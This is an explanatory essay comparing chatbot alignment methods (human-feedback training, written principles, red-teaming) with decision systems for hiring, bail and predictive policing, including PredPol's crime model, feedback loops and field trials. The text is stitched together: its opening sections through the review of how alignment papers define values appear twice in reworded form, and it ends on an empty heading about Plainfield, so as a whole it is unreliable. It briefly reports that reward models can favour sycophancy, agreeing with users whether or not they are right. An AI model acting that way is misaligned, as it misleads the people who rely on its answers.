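# Value alignment beyond chatbots: predictive policing, judicial risk scores and hiring systems

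## Chatbots, decision systems and the question of transfer

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with human intentions or values. People disagree about whose intentions and which values should count. Most recent work on the problem concerns language models, which are trained to predict text, and especially chatbots, which are language models trained further to converse and follow instructions. Police forces, courts and employers rely on a different kind of software, decision systems, which produce a score, rank or recommendation that someone uses to decide where to patrol, whom to keep in jail before trial or whom to interview.

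Researchers have mostly studied chatbots and decision systems separately. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on alignment and legal theory, notes in a footnote that much of the large literature on bail decisions and predictive policing deals with systems unlike those that most alignment worries are about. The separation is getting harder to maintain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) counts anything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model as a possible decision system. Whether the lessons developers learned from aligning chatbots help with systems that sort people depends on what exactly those lessons are and on how the sorting systems work.

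### How developers align a chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) points out that the original GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. This is consistent with learning only to continue text, because a question followed by more questions is a likely piece of text.

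Alignment training turns a pretrained language model into something people can use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and much later work builds on it. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers that a model had produced. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered prompts without human involvement. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

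The usual way to get a number out of a ranking is to assume that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 for A means that A should be chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

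The procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked well. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people value. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that a language model pushed hard towards high reward may drift from what humans want, and that reward models trained on subjective judgements can favour sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

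Developers have since changed this method. Direct preference optimisation, explained for newcomers in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmful answers with a short list of written principles. Their model drafted an answer, criticised it against a principle and revised it, and the researchers trained the model on the revisions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, an AI compared the answers. Anthropic, the company behind that work, published a much longer document for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, explain the reasons for most of its rules, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the text directly in training,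 to generate data and to rank responses. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most providers still rely heavily on human feedback and disclose little about how they use it.

Developers test chatbots as well as training them. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful answers before the product is released. Developers use the faults they find to improve the product, sometimes quickly. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with this largely by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and left the deeper repair to the training of later models.

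*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set out a goal for this training that has lasted, an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness means making a clear attempt at the task, asking for missing details and redirecting a badly conceived request. Honesty means giving accurate information with well-judged confidence, so that an assistant claiming to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Harmlessness includes refusing to help with dangerous acts, taking care when advice may have serious consequences for someone, and not being discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias". The ban on discrimination matters most for hiring and criminal justice. Millière reads the three criteria as norms of speech, since a standard language model only produces language, but an employer's shortlist is hardly speech in that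 sense.

### How an institution builds a decision system

When a company or court sets up a decision system, it starts with a target, the quantity it wants to know, and no contractors compare answers as they do in chatbot training. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, and an employer wants to know whether an applicant will do the job well.

Usually nobody has recorded the target, so the builders use a proxy from the records they have. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, show how badly a proxy can fail. Tools for judges use re-arrest in place of crime. Police arrest people of different races at different rates even for offences that those groups commit about equally often, so a model that predicts re-arrest accurately can still predict crime badly.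 In health care, builders have used the cost of patients' treatment in place of their health. Because Black patients receive worse care, this makes them look less ill than they are.

Next the builders fit a model to past cases. The model may be a simple weighted sum of a few facts or something far more elaborate. It produces an estimate for each new person, such as a 62% chance that an applicant will stay in the job for a year. Someone must then set a threshold for acting on the estimate, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, a value judgment that the data cannot settle. Suppose an employer thinks a bad hire is four times as harmful as missing a good one. Then it should call only people whose chance of working out is above 80%, because at exactly 80% the expected losses from calling and not calling are equal. If the employer thinks both errors are equally harmful,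 the threshold falls to 50%.

Last, the score goes to an official, who may or may not act on it. Liu and colleagues insist on distinguishing the prediction, the decision and the eventual outcome. In one of their examples, a large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so a more accurate model would have changed very little.

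There is a further catch in the records themselves. A lender learns who defaults only among the people to whom it lent money, and a court learns who is re-arrested only among the people it released. Statisticians speak of selective labels. For the employer, the gap between what it wants and what it can estimate looks like this:

- wanted: P(does the job well | file)
- estimated: P(stayed a year | file, and hired)

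The model estimates the probability of the proxy rather than the target, and only among people the company hired. Methods from causal inference can sometimes correct for the missing applicants, but Coston and colleagues explain that the simpler methods require data on everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Hiring data rarely include a recruiter's impression of someone at an interview.

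Decisions can also change the outcomes that later models learn from. When a child-welfare agency investigates a family and then provides services, it may prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred. A model trained on the resulting records without accounting for this will tend to overlook the very families that an investigation would help.

### One applicant, two systems

A hypothetical applicant for a call centre job has a file showing six years of shop work, then two years at home looking after a parent. The applicant asks a chatbot to write a covering letter from the file. The company runs the same file through its scoring model, which has learned from data on former employees that people with career gaps tend to leave early.

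The applicant can read the chatbot's letter and judge it. If it sounds stiff or makes too much of the two years at home, the applicant can ask for another. The contractors who compared answers during training could judge them in much the same way, since most of what makes a letter good is on the page. The scoring model gives the applicant a 0.62 probability of staying with the company, below the company's threshold of 0.70. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the prediction is good. The company can only check whether, among many people with scores near 0.62, roughly 62% stayed, and it can check that only for those it hired.

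The applicant suffers the consequences of a mistake in both cases, but chose to use the chatbot and did not choose the decision system. The users of a decision system, as Liu and colleagues put it, are institutions, and the people it is applied to can only respond, appeal or contest. They can do so only if they know about the score.

Chatbots and hiring systems also differ in how easily people can discover their mistakes. An applicant using a chatbot can see at once that a letter is clumsy. They may miss an invented qualification or enjoy a flattering verdict on a weak application, but they have the text and can check it. A company that hires someone who leaves after a month finds out within that month. If it rejects someone who would have stayed for ten years, it never finds out, because there will be no record of those ten years. Retraining on last year's hires still leaves such people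 out of the data, and in some systems it makes the problem worse through a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs shape the data for the next round.

So far the chatbot has been helping the applicant, but a recruiter could paste the same file into the same chatbot and ask whether to call the applicant. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a model's principals, on whose behalf it should act, from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. By helpfulness they typically mean helpfulness towards principals. The applicant was a principal and is now a third party, though neither the file nor the model has changed. The recruiter and a rejected applicant clearly illustrate a general difficulty that Askell and colleagues had noted five years earlier: a single assistant very probably cannot be fully aligned with any two different people, so its makers need to know whom they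 are aligning it with.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues searched the alignment literature for a worked-out account of values, which could have been applied to the recruiter's case, but mostly did not find one. They started from four seed papers, each with more than 1,000 citations: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, the InstructGPT paper, the paper that proposed "helpful, honest and harmless", and a 2022 Anthropic paper on training an assistant with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these, sorted them by citations, and kept 94 after removing those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two readers from a team of five then answered a list of questions about each paper.

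Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, typically as choices between two answers, while 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, and 91% do not name any particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues are franker than most about whose preferences they used. They write that they aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and to their own, because they wrote the instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

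These percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between their readers overall, yet the fifteen items they list average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22 (it runs low when most answers are the same, as here). Agreement was higher on the items about preferences and measurability. I would be surprised if a second team got 79% again, but a difference of a few percentage points would not change the broad finding that most of these papers leave values undefined and work with preferences.

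## Chatbots, decision systems and the question of transfer

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act according to human intentions or values. People disagree about whose intentions and which values should count. Most recent work on the problem concerns language models, which are trained to predict text, and especially chatbots, which are language models trained further to converse and follow instructions. Police forces, courts and employers rely on a different kind of software, called decision systems. These produce a score, a rank or a recommendation, which someone uses to decide where to patrol, whom to keep in jail before trial or whom to interview.

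Researchers have mostly studied chatbots and decision systems separately. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on alignment and legal theory, notes in a footnote that much of the large literature on bail decisions and predictive policing deals with systems unlike those that most alignment worries are about. The separation is getting harder to maintain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) counts anything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model as a possible decision system. The lessons developers learned from aligning chatbots may help with systems that sort people, depending on what exactly those lessons are and how those systems work.

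### How developers align a chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data. Millière (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that OpenAI's original GPT-3, a base model, often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Such responses are plausible continuations of a text that begins with a question.

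Alignment training turns a pretrained language model into something people can use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and much later work builds on it. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered prompts without human involvement. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

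The usual way to get a number out of a ranking is to assume that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, and a gap of 2 in A's favor means A should be chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

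The procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked well. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people value. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that a language model trained heavily for high reward may drift from what people want, and that reward models trained on subjective judgements can favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

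Developers have since modified this method. Direct preference optimisation, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers, drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmful answers with a short list of written principles. Their model drafted an answer, criticised it against the principles and revised it, and the researchers trained the model on the revisions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, an AI compared the answers. Anthropic, the company behind that work, published a much longer document for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, try to give reasons for their rules. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the text directly in training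 to generate data and rank responses. Most providers still rely heavily on human feedback and disclose little about how they use it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*.

Besides training a model, developers test it through red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful answers so that the developers can address them. Developers sometimes use a quick fix. In its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with this mostly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and left a more thorough fix to the training of later models.

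Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave the aim of this work its standard wording in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*: an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness means making a clear attempt at the task, asking for missing details and redirecting a badly conceived request. Honesty means giving accurate information with well-judged confidence, so that an assistant claiming to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Harmlessness means refusing to help with dangerous acts and taking care when advice may have serious consequences. It also means not discriminating, "either directly or through subtext or bias", which is the requirement that matters most for hiring and criminal justice. Millière treats the minimal norms for a chatbot as norms of speech, because a standard language model only produces language, but an employer's shortlist is hardly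 speech in that sense.

### How an institution builds a decision system

A company or court setting up a decision system starts with a target, the quantity it wants to know, rather than having contractors compare answers. For example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, and an employer wants to know whether an applicant will do the job well.

Usually nobody has recorded the target, so builders use a proxy from the records. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly proxies can mislead. Tools for judges use re-arrest as a proxy for crime. Police arrest people of different races at different rates even for offences they commit about equally often, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately but crime badly. In health care, builders have used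 the cost of treatment as a proxy for health. Because Black patients receive worse care, this makes them look less ill than they are.

Next the builders fit a model to past cases. The model may be a simple weighted sum of a few facts or something far more elaborate, but it produces an estimate for each new person, such as a 62% chance that an applicant will stay in the job for a year. Someone must then set a threshold for acting on the estimate. This step plainly involves values, because the data can't show how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. If an employer thinks making a bad hire is four times as bad as missing a good one, it should call only people whose chance of working out is above 80%, because at exactly 80% the expected losses from calling and not calling are equal. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%.

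Last, the score goes to an official, who may not act on it. Liu and colleagues insist on separating the prediction, the decision and the outcome. They give the example of a large pilot study in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so a more accurate model would have changed very little.

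There is a further catch in the records themselves. A lender learns who defaults only among the people to whom it lent money, and a court learns about re-arrests only among the people it released. Statisticians speak of selective labels. For the employer, the gap between what it wants and what it can estimate looks like this:

- wanted: P(does the job well | file)
- estimated: P(stayed a year | file, and hired)

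The model estimates the probability of a proxy rather than of the target, and its data leave out the people the company turned away. Methods from causal inference can sometimes correct for the missing people, but Coston and colleagues explain that the simpler methods require data on everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Hiring data rarely include, for example, a recruiter's impression of a candidate at an interview.

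Decisions can also change the outcomes that later models learn from. When a child-welfare agency investigates a family and provides services, it may prevent harm. A model trained on the resulting records without accounting for this will tend not to flag the very families that an investigation would help.

### One applicant, two systems

A hypothetical applicant for a call-centre job has a file showing six years of shop work, then two years at home looking after a parent. The applicant asks a chatbot to write a covering letter from the file. The company runs the same file through its scoring model, which has learned from data on former employees that people with career gaps are more likely to leave early.

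The chatbot writes a letter that the applicant can read and judge. If it sounds stiff or makes too much of the two years at home, the applicant can say so and get another. The contractors who compared answers during training could judge them in much the same way, since most of what makes a letter good is visible on the page. The scoring model, by contrast, returns 0.62, which is below the company's threshold of 0.70. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is a good answer. The company can only check whether, among many people with scores near 0.62, roughly 62% stayed, and only for those it hired.

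Mistakes by a chatbot and by a decision system both harm the applicant, but only the chatbot was the applicant's choice. The users of a decision system, as Liu and colleagues put it, are institutions, and the people it scores can only respond, appeal or contest. They can do so only if they know about the score.

Mistakes also come to light at different times. An applicant can see at once that a chatbot has written a clumsy letter. The applicant may miss an invented qualification, or may not question a flattering verdict on a weak application, but has the text and can check it. A company that hires someone who leaves after a month discovers the mistake within that month, but it never finds out that a person it rejected would have stayed for ten years, because no record of those years will exist. Retraining on last year's hires doesn't supply the missing records, and in some systems it makes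 the problem worse through a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs shape the data for the next round.

So far the chatbot has been helping the applicant. Suppose the recruiter now pastes the file into the same chatbot and asks whether to call this person. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a model's principals, on whose behalf it should act, from third parties, whose interests it should merely take into account, and by helpfulness they typically mean helpfulness towards principals. The applicant was a principal and is now a third party, though neither the file nor the model has changed. A recruiter and a rejected candidate clearly illustrate a more general difficulty. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a single assistant very probably cannot be fully aligned with any two different people, so its makers need to know whom they are aligning it with.

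### What alignment researchers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked in the alignment literature for a worked-out account of values, which would help with the recruiter's case, and mostly did not find one. Their review, published in August 2026, starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, the InstructGPT paper, the paper that proposed "helpful, honest and harmless", and a 2022 paper on training an assistant with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these, sorted them by citations, excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two readers from a team of five then answered a list of questions about each paper.

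Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, typically as choices between two answers, while 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, and 91% do not name any particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues state more openly than most whose preferences they used. They aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to their own preferences as the researchers who wrote the instructions.

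These percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues put the agreement between their readers at around 85% overall, yet the fifteen items they list average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value at all, readers agreed 75% of the time, and kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22. Kappa runs low when most answers are the same, as they were here. Agreement was better on the items about preferences and measurability. A second team might well get a figure other than 79%, but a difference of a few points would not change the broad finding that most of these papers leave values undefined and work with preferences.

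The sampling is a more serious limit for courts and hiring. The review draws only on papers that cite at least one of four works. Three of these are about language assistants, and the fourth, from 2017, is about training simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Researchers who use audits and measurement theory to study risk scores for judges have little reason to cite any of them. The review therefore cannot show whether researchers on decision systems also neglect to define values. Coston and colleagues do define alignment, calling a system value-aligned if its goals and behaviour comply with the collective values of the relevant stakeholders, who may include the communities it affects and the frontline staff who work with it. They add that the system must first predict what its builders think it predicts, since otherwise later attempts to align it may fail or even backfire.

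### Three senses of transfer

People who disagree about whether alignment research carries over to decision systems may be asking different questions. Some are asking about its concepts, such as whether a diagnosis made for chatbots also fits a risk score. The concepts look likely to carry over, because a reward model and a record of re-arrests are both proxies for something that nobody could measure directly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, already uses predictive policing as an example of misalignment. Millière would apply the term "alignment" to any system that has enough freedom in its behaviour to be worth steering and poses a notable risk if left alone, which excludes a pocket calculator. A risk score is a less clear case because it is a single number, though its builders can still steer it a good deal through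 their choice of proxy and threshold.

Others use "transfer" to mean applying chatbot alignment techniques to decision systems. Training on human feedback isn't limited to text, since it was first used with robots and Atari games. But it requires a judge who can tell which output is better, and a contractor who sees the scores 0.62 and 0.71 beside an applicant's file has little basis for choosing between them. Written principles require a model that can read them, and a scoring model that only computes a weighted sum can't. Testing is easier to transfer, because anyone with access to a scoring model can change the name on a file and check whether the score changes.

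The third sense concerns behaviour, specifically whether a chatbot that is courteous and fair in conversation stays fair when it makes decisions about people. Ouyang and colleagues gave early reasons for doubt. Only 3.5% of the prompts in their comparison data asked for classification, compared with 45.6% for generating text, and InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of bias. They advised using language models only with great care, or not at all, in law enforcement and in determining who is eligible for employment. Their models are long out of date, and developers now train for much more, so these doubts are only a reason to test current models.

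Among the cases that follow, only the first two of these three questions apply to PredPol's forecasts of where crime will happen, the COMPAS risk score for defendants and Amazon's abandoned recruiting model, because none of these systems had alignment training. All three apply when a chatbot reads the résumés or judges the defendant, because its alignment training may not carry over to those tasks.

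## Predictive policing: PredPol and the data police produce

PredPol started in 2012 as a company selling American police departments daily forecasts of where crime was likely to happen. By 2015 almost sixty US cities used it, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Outsiders know more about its software than about most police systems, because its founders published the formula and ran field trials, and journalists later found nearly three years of its forecasts on an unprotected server.

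### From earthquakes to burglaries

Burglaries cluster in place and time, much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. In 2011, Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, borrowed a model from seismology to describe this. The version that became PredPol divides a city into boxes 150 metres across and computes a crime rate for each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

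Here λ(t) is the predicted crime rate in a box at time t, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in that box, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ is high where police recorded many crimes over the past year. Each new crime immediately adds θω to the rate, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, one burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.03 crimes per day. About half of that increase is gone after a week, and in total it adds 0.3 expected crimes.

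The software needed only the type, place and time of each recorded crime. In the Los Angeles trials it ranked the boxes early each morning and put the top 20 for each shift on a map, which officers received at roll call.

Chicago's police tried to forecast which people, rather than which places, would be involved in violence, using a "heat list" officially called the Strategic Subject List. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) describe how a police commander visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel in late 2013 and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police, but an analysis of locations and arrests had put him on the list with about 400 others. American Scientist's *Beyond Data-Driven Policing* points out that this kind of data can identify likely victims as well as likely offenders. A commander's warning makes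 little sense for a likely victim. PredPol's boxes did not identify individuals and could move from one shift to the next, although people who lived in one might encounter more police.

### The feedback loop

Both kinds of forecast rely on records that the police partly create. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the first has 11 recorded incidents and the second has 10. The department sends all its patrols to the district with more recorded incidents, officers find one incident a day, and nobody records crime where there is no patrol. After 30 days the first district has 41 recorded incidents and the second still has 10. An analyst relying on these records would conclude that the first district has about four times as much crime, and another month of data would make the error worse.

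Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less drastic rule, under which an officer visits each district with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. They modelled this as an urn that holds a red ball for each incident in one district and a black ball for each incident in the other. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

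When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 11 red balls and 10 of the other color, the share settles between roughly 35% and 70% about 90% of the time. Later data don't correct the share toward 50%, because the urn's contents determine where the data are collected.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues define effective policing as giving each district police in proportion to its crime, which here means 52% for the second district. In the urn, that district eventually gets 100%. If the process followed its average course from ten balls of each colour, however, the district's share would reach 90% only after hundreds of billions of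 recorded incidents. Real forecasting systems discard old records, which makes this happen much faster. Ensign and colleagues ran another simulation using estimated drug crime in two Oakland districts, with each ball having a 1% chance of vanishing each day. The district that should have received 56.7% of patrols was receiving all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

Their correction gives less weight to incidents found where patrols were more likely to go. The department keeps each incident with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose two districts have equal crime, 900 of 1,000 patrols go to the first and 100 to the second, and one patrol in ten finds a crime. Officers find 90 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second. The department keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine tenths of the 10, so it adds nine incidents to each district's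 record. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give extra weight to people their sample was less likely to include.

This works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. In the example that ended at 41 to 10, the first district was certain to get the patrol, so the rule would discard everything officers found there and the record would stay at 11 to 10. The department would avoid the false trend but learn nothing about the second district. PredPol's list of top boxes has the same problem if officers follow it strictly. When Ensign and colleagues repaired a simulated PredPol, they made it choose between districts at random, in proportion to their predicted rates. They also assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate, and concede that the correction might fail otherwise.

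Victims' reports weaken the loop because people also call the police from districts without patrols. Suppose the department gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, and residents report crime at its true rate. For the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the equations in the urn paper then give the second district a long-run share of 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This error is much smaller than a share of 100% would be, but in simulations of PredPol itself the loop persisted even with many reports.

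However, residents don't all report crime at the same rate. According to US government figures cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Police using forecasts based on victims' calls could therefore send extra patrols to Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods that have no more crime than others. *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* also disputes the claim that training on victims' reports makes these tools less biased.

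### Oakland's drug records

To measure the bias in police records, researchers need another count of crime, and for most offences no local one exists. For drug offences in Oakland, California, Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each small area. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

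Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each area. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Lum and Isaac then added feedback to the simulation by assuming that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they fed the extra crimes back in, the gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city kept growing.

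PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The company left out drug offences and arrests, partly because of the risk of bias, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland analysis used drugs because an independent survey existed, and that the argument applies to any model trained on unadjusted police records. That is fair about the mechanism, but the Oakland figures probably overstate what would happen with a burglary forecast, because police find drug possession mostly by looking for it and usually learn of a burglary when the victim calls. The 20% was also an assumption rather than a measurement.

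### What happened in the field

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the main evidence in PredPol's favour. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a crime analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 boxes on a map per shift where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw decided which map officers received that day. The maps looked alike, and nobody told the officers there were two kinds. The trial ran between November 2011 and January 2013 and covered 510 days, counting each division separately.

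The algorithm forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, each measured on days when officers were not using that map. Randomly placed boxes would have contained about 1%. In two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for a local analyst's.

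It is much less clear whether the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. Mohler and colleagues compared days with more and less patrolling, and estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) accept that the trial was not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more.

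The 7.4% figure is open to doubt because the random draw decided which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there between calls, so they had less time for it on busy days. That could make heavy patrolling coincide with low crime even if patrols deterred nobody. Comparing all the algorithm days with all the analyst days avoids this problem and shows a tiny difference. Foothill had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days, while North Hollywood averaged 8.7 and 8.9 a day. The estimates imply a difference of about a third of a crime a day, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors served on its board of advisors.

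Brantingham and colleagues also used the trial to look for racial bias. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Because the trial compared the algorithm's maps with the analysts' maps, it can't reveal a bias that both shared. The researchers also had no data on stops that did not lead to an arrest.

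Jabri, who was not connected with the company, did find that the extra patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. In November 2019 a US jurisdiction of more than a million people added burglary to the crimes that its day-shift forecasts covered. The software kept computing boxes under the old settings without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. The racial gap in arrests for serious violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell. Jabri found weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents.

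Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter serious crime, a successful forecast reduces recorded crime in the boxes it flags, and later forecasts will tend to move elsewhere. Forecasting traffic offences would have the opposite effect, because officers see more of these offences where they patrol.

### The case for forecasting places

Police have to choose where to patrol, and crime is highly concentrated. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Doing without software doesn't remove the bias in the records, since human planners often use the same data, and Lum and Isaac acknowledge that their use of it has often led to unequal policing too. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 report from the US think tank R Street Institute, presents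 place-based forecasting as a natural extension of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers in small, high-crime areas. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that grades crime programmes, rates hot spots policing as effective against overall crime. It rates PredPol's model one step lower, as promising, on the basis of the Los Angeles trial.

After Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% there while it rose in other zones, but the zones were not chosen at random. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a randomised RAND Corporation evaluation of a different forecasting model found no meaningful drop in property crime. The R Street Institute, a think tank, concludes that more rigorous tests have produced more modest findings. The evidence for sending officers to high-crime places is much stronger than the evidence that an elaborate forecast identifies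 those places better than a simple count of past crimes.

A forecast can also prompt responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of land use found that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. Community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used the data to choose sites for affordable homes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes this example and a much less encouraging one from Plainfield, also in New Jersey.

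### Plainfield, and the end of PredPol

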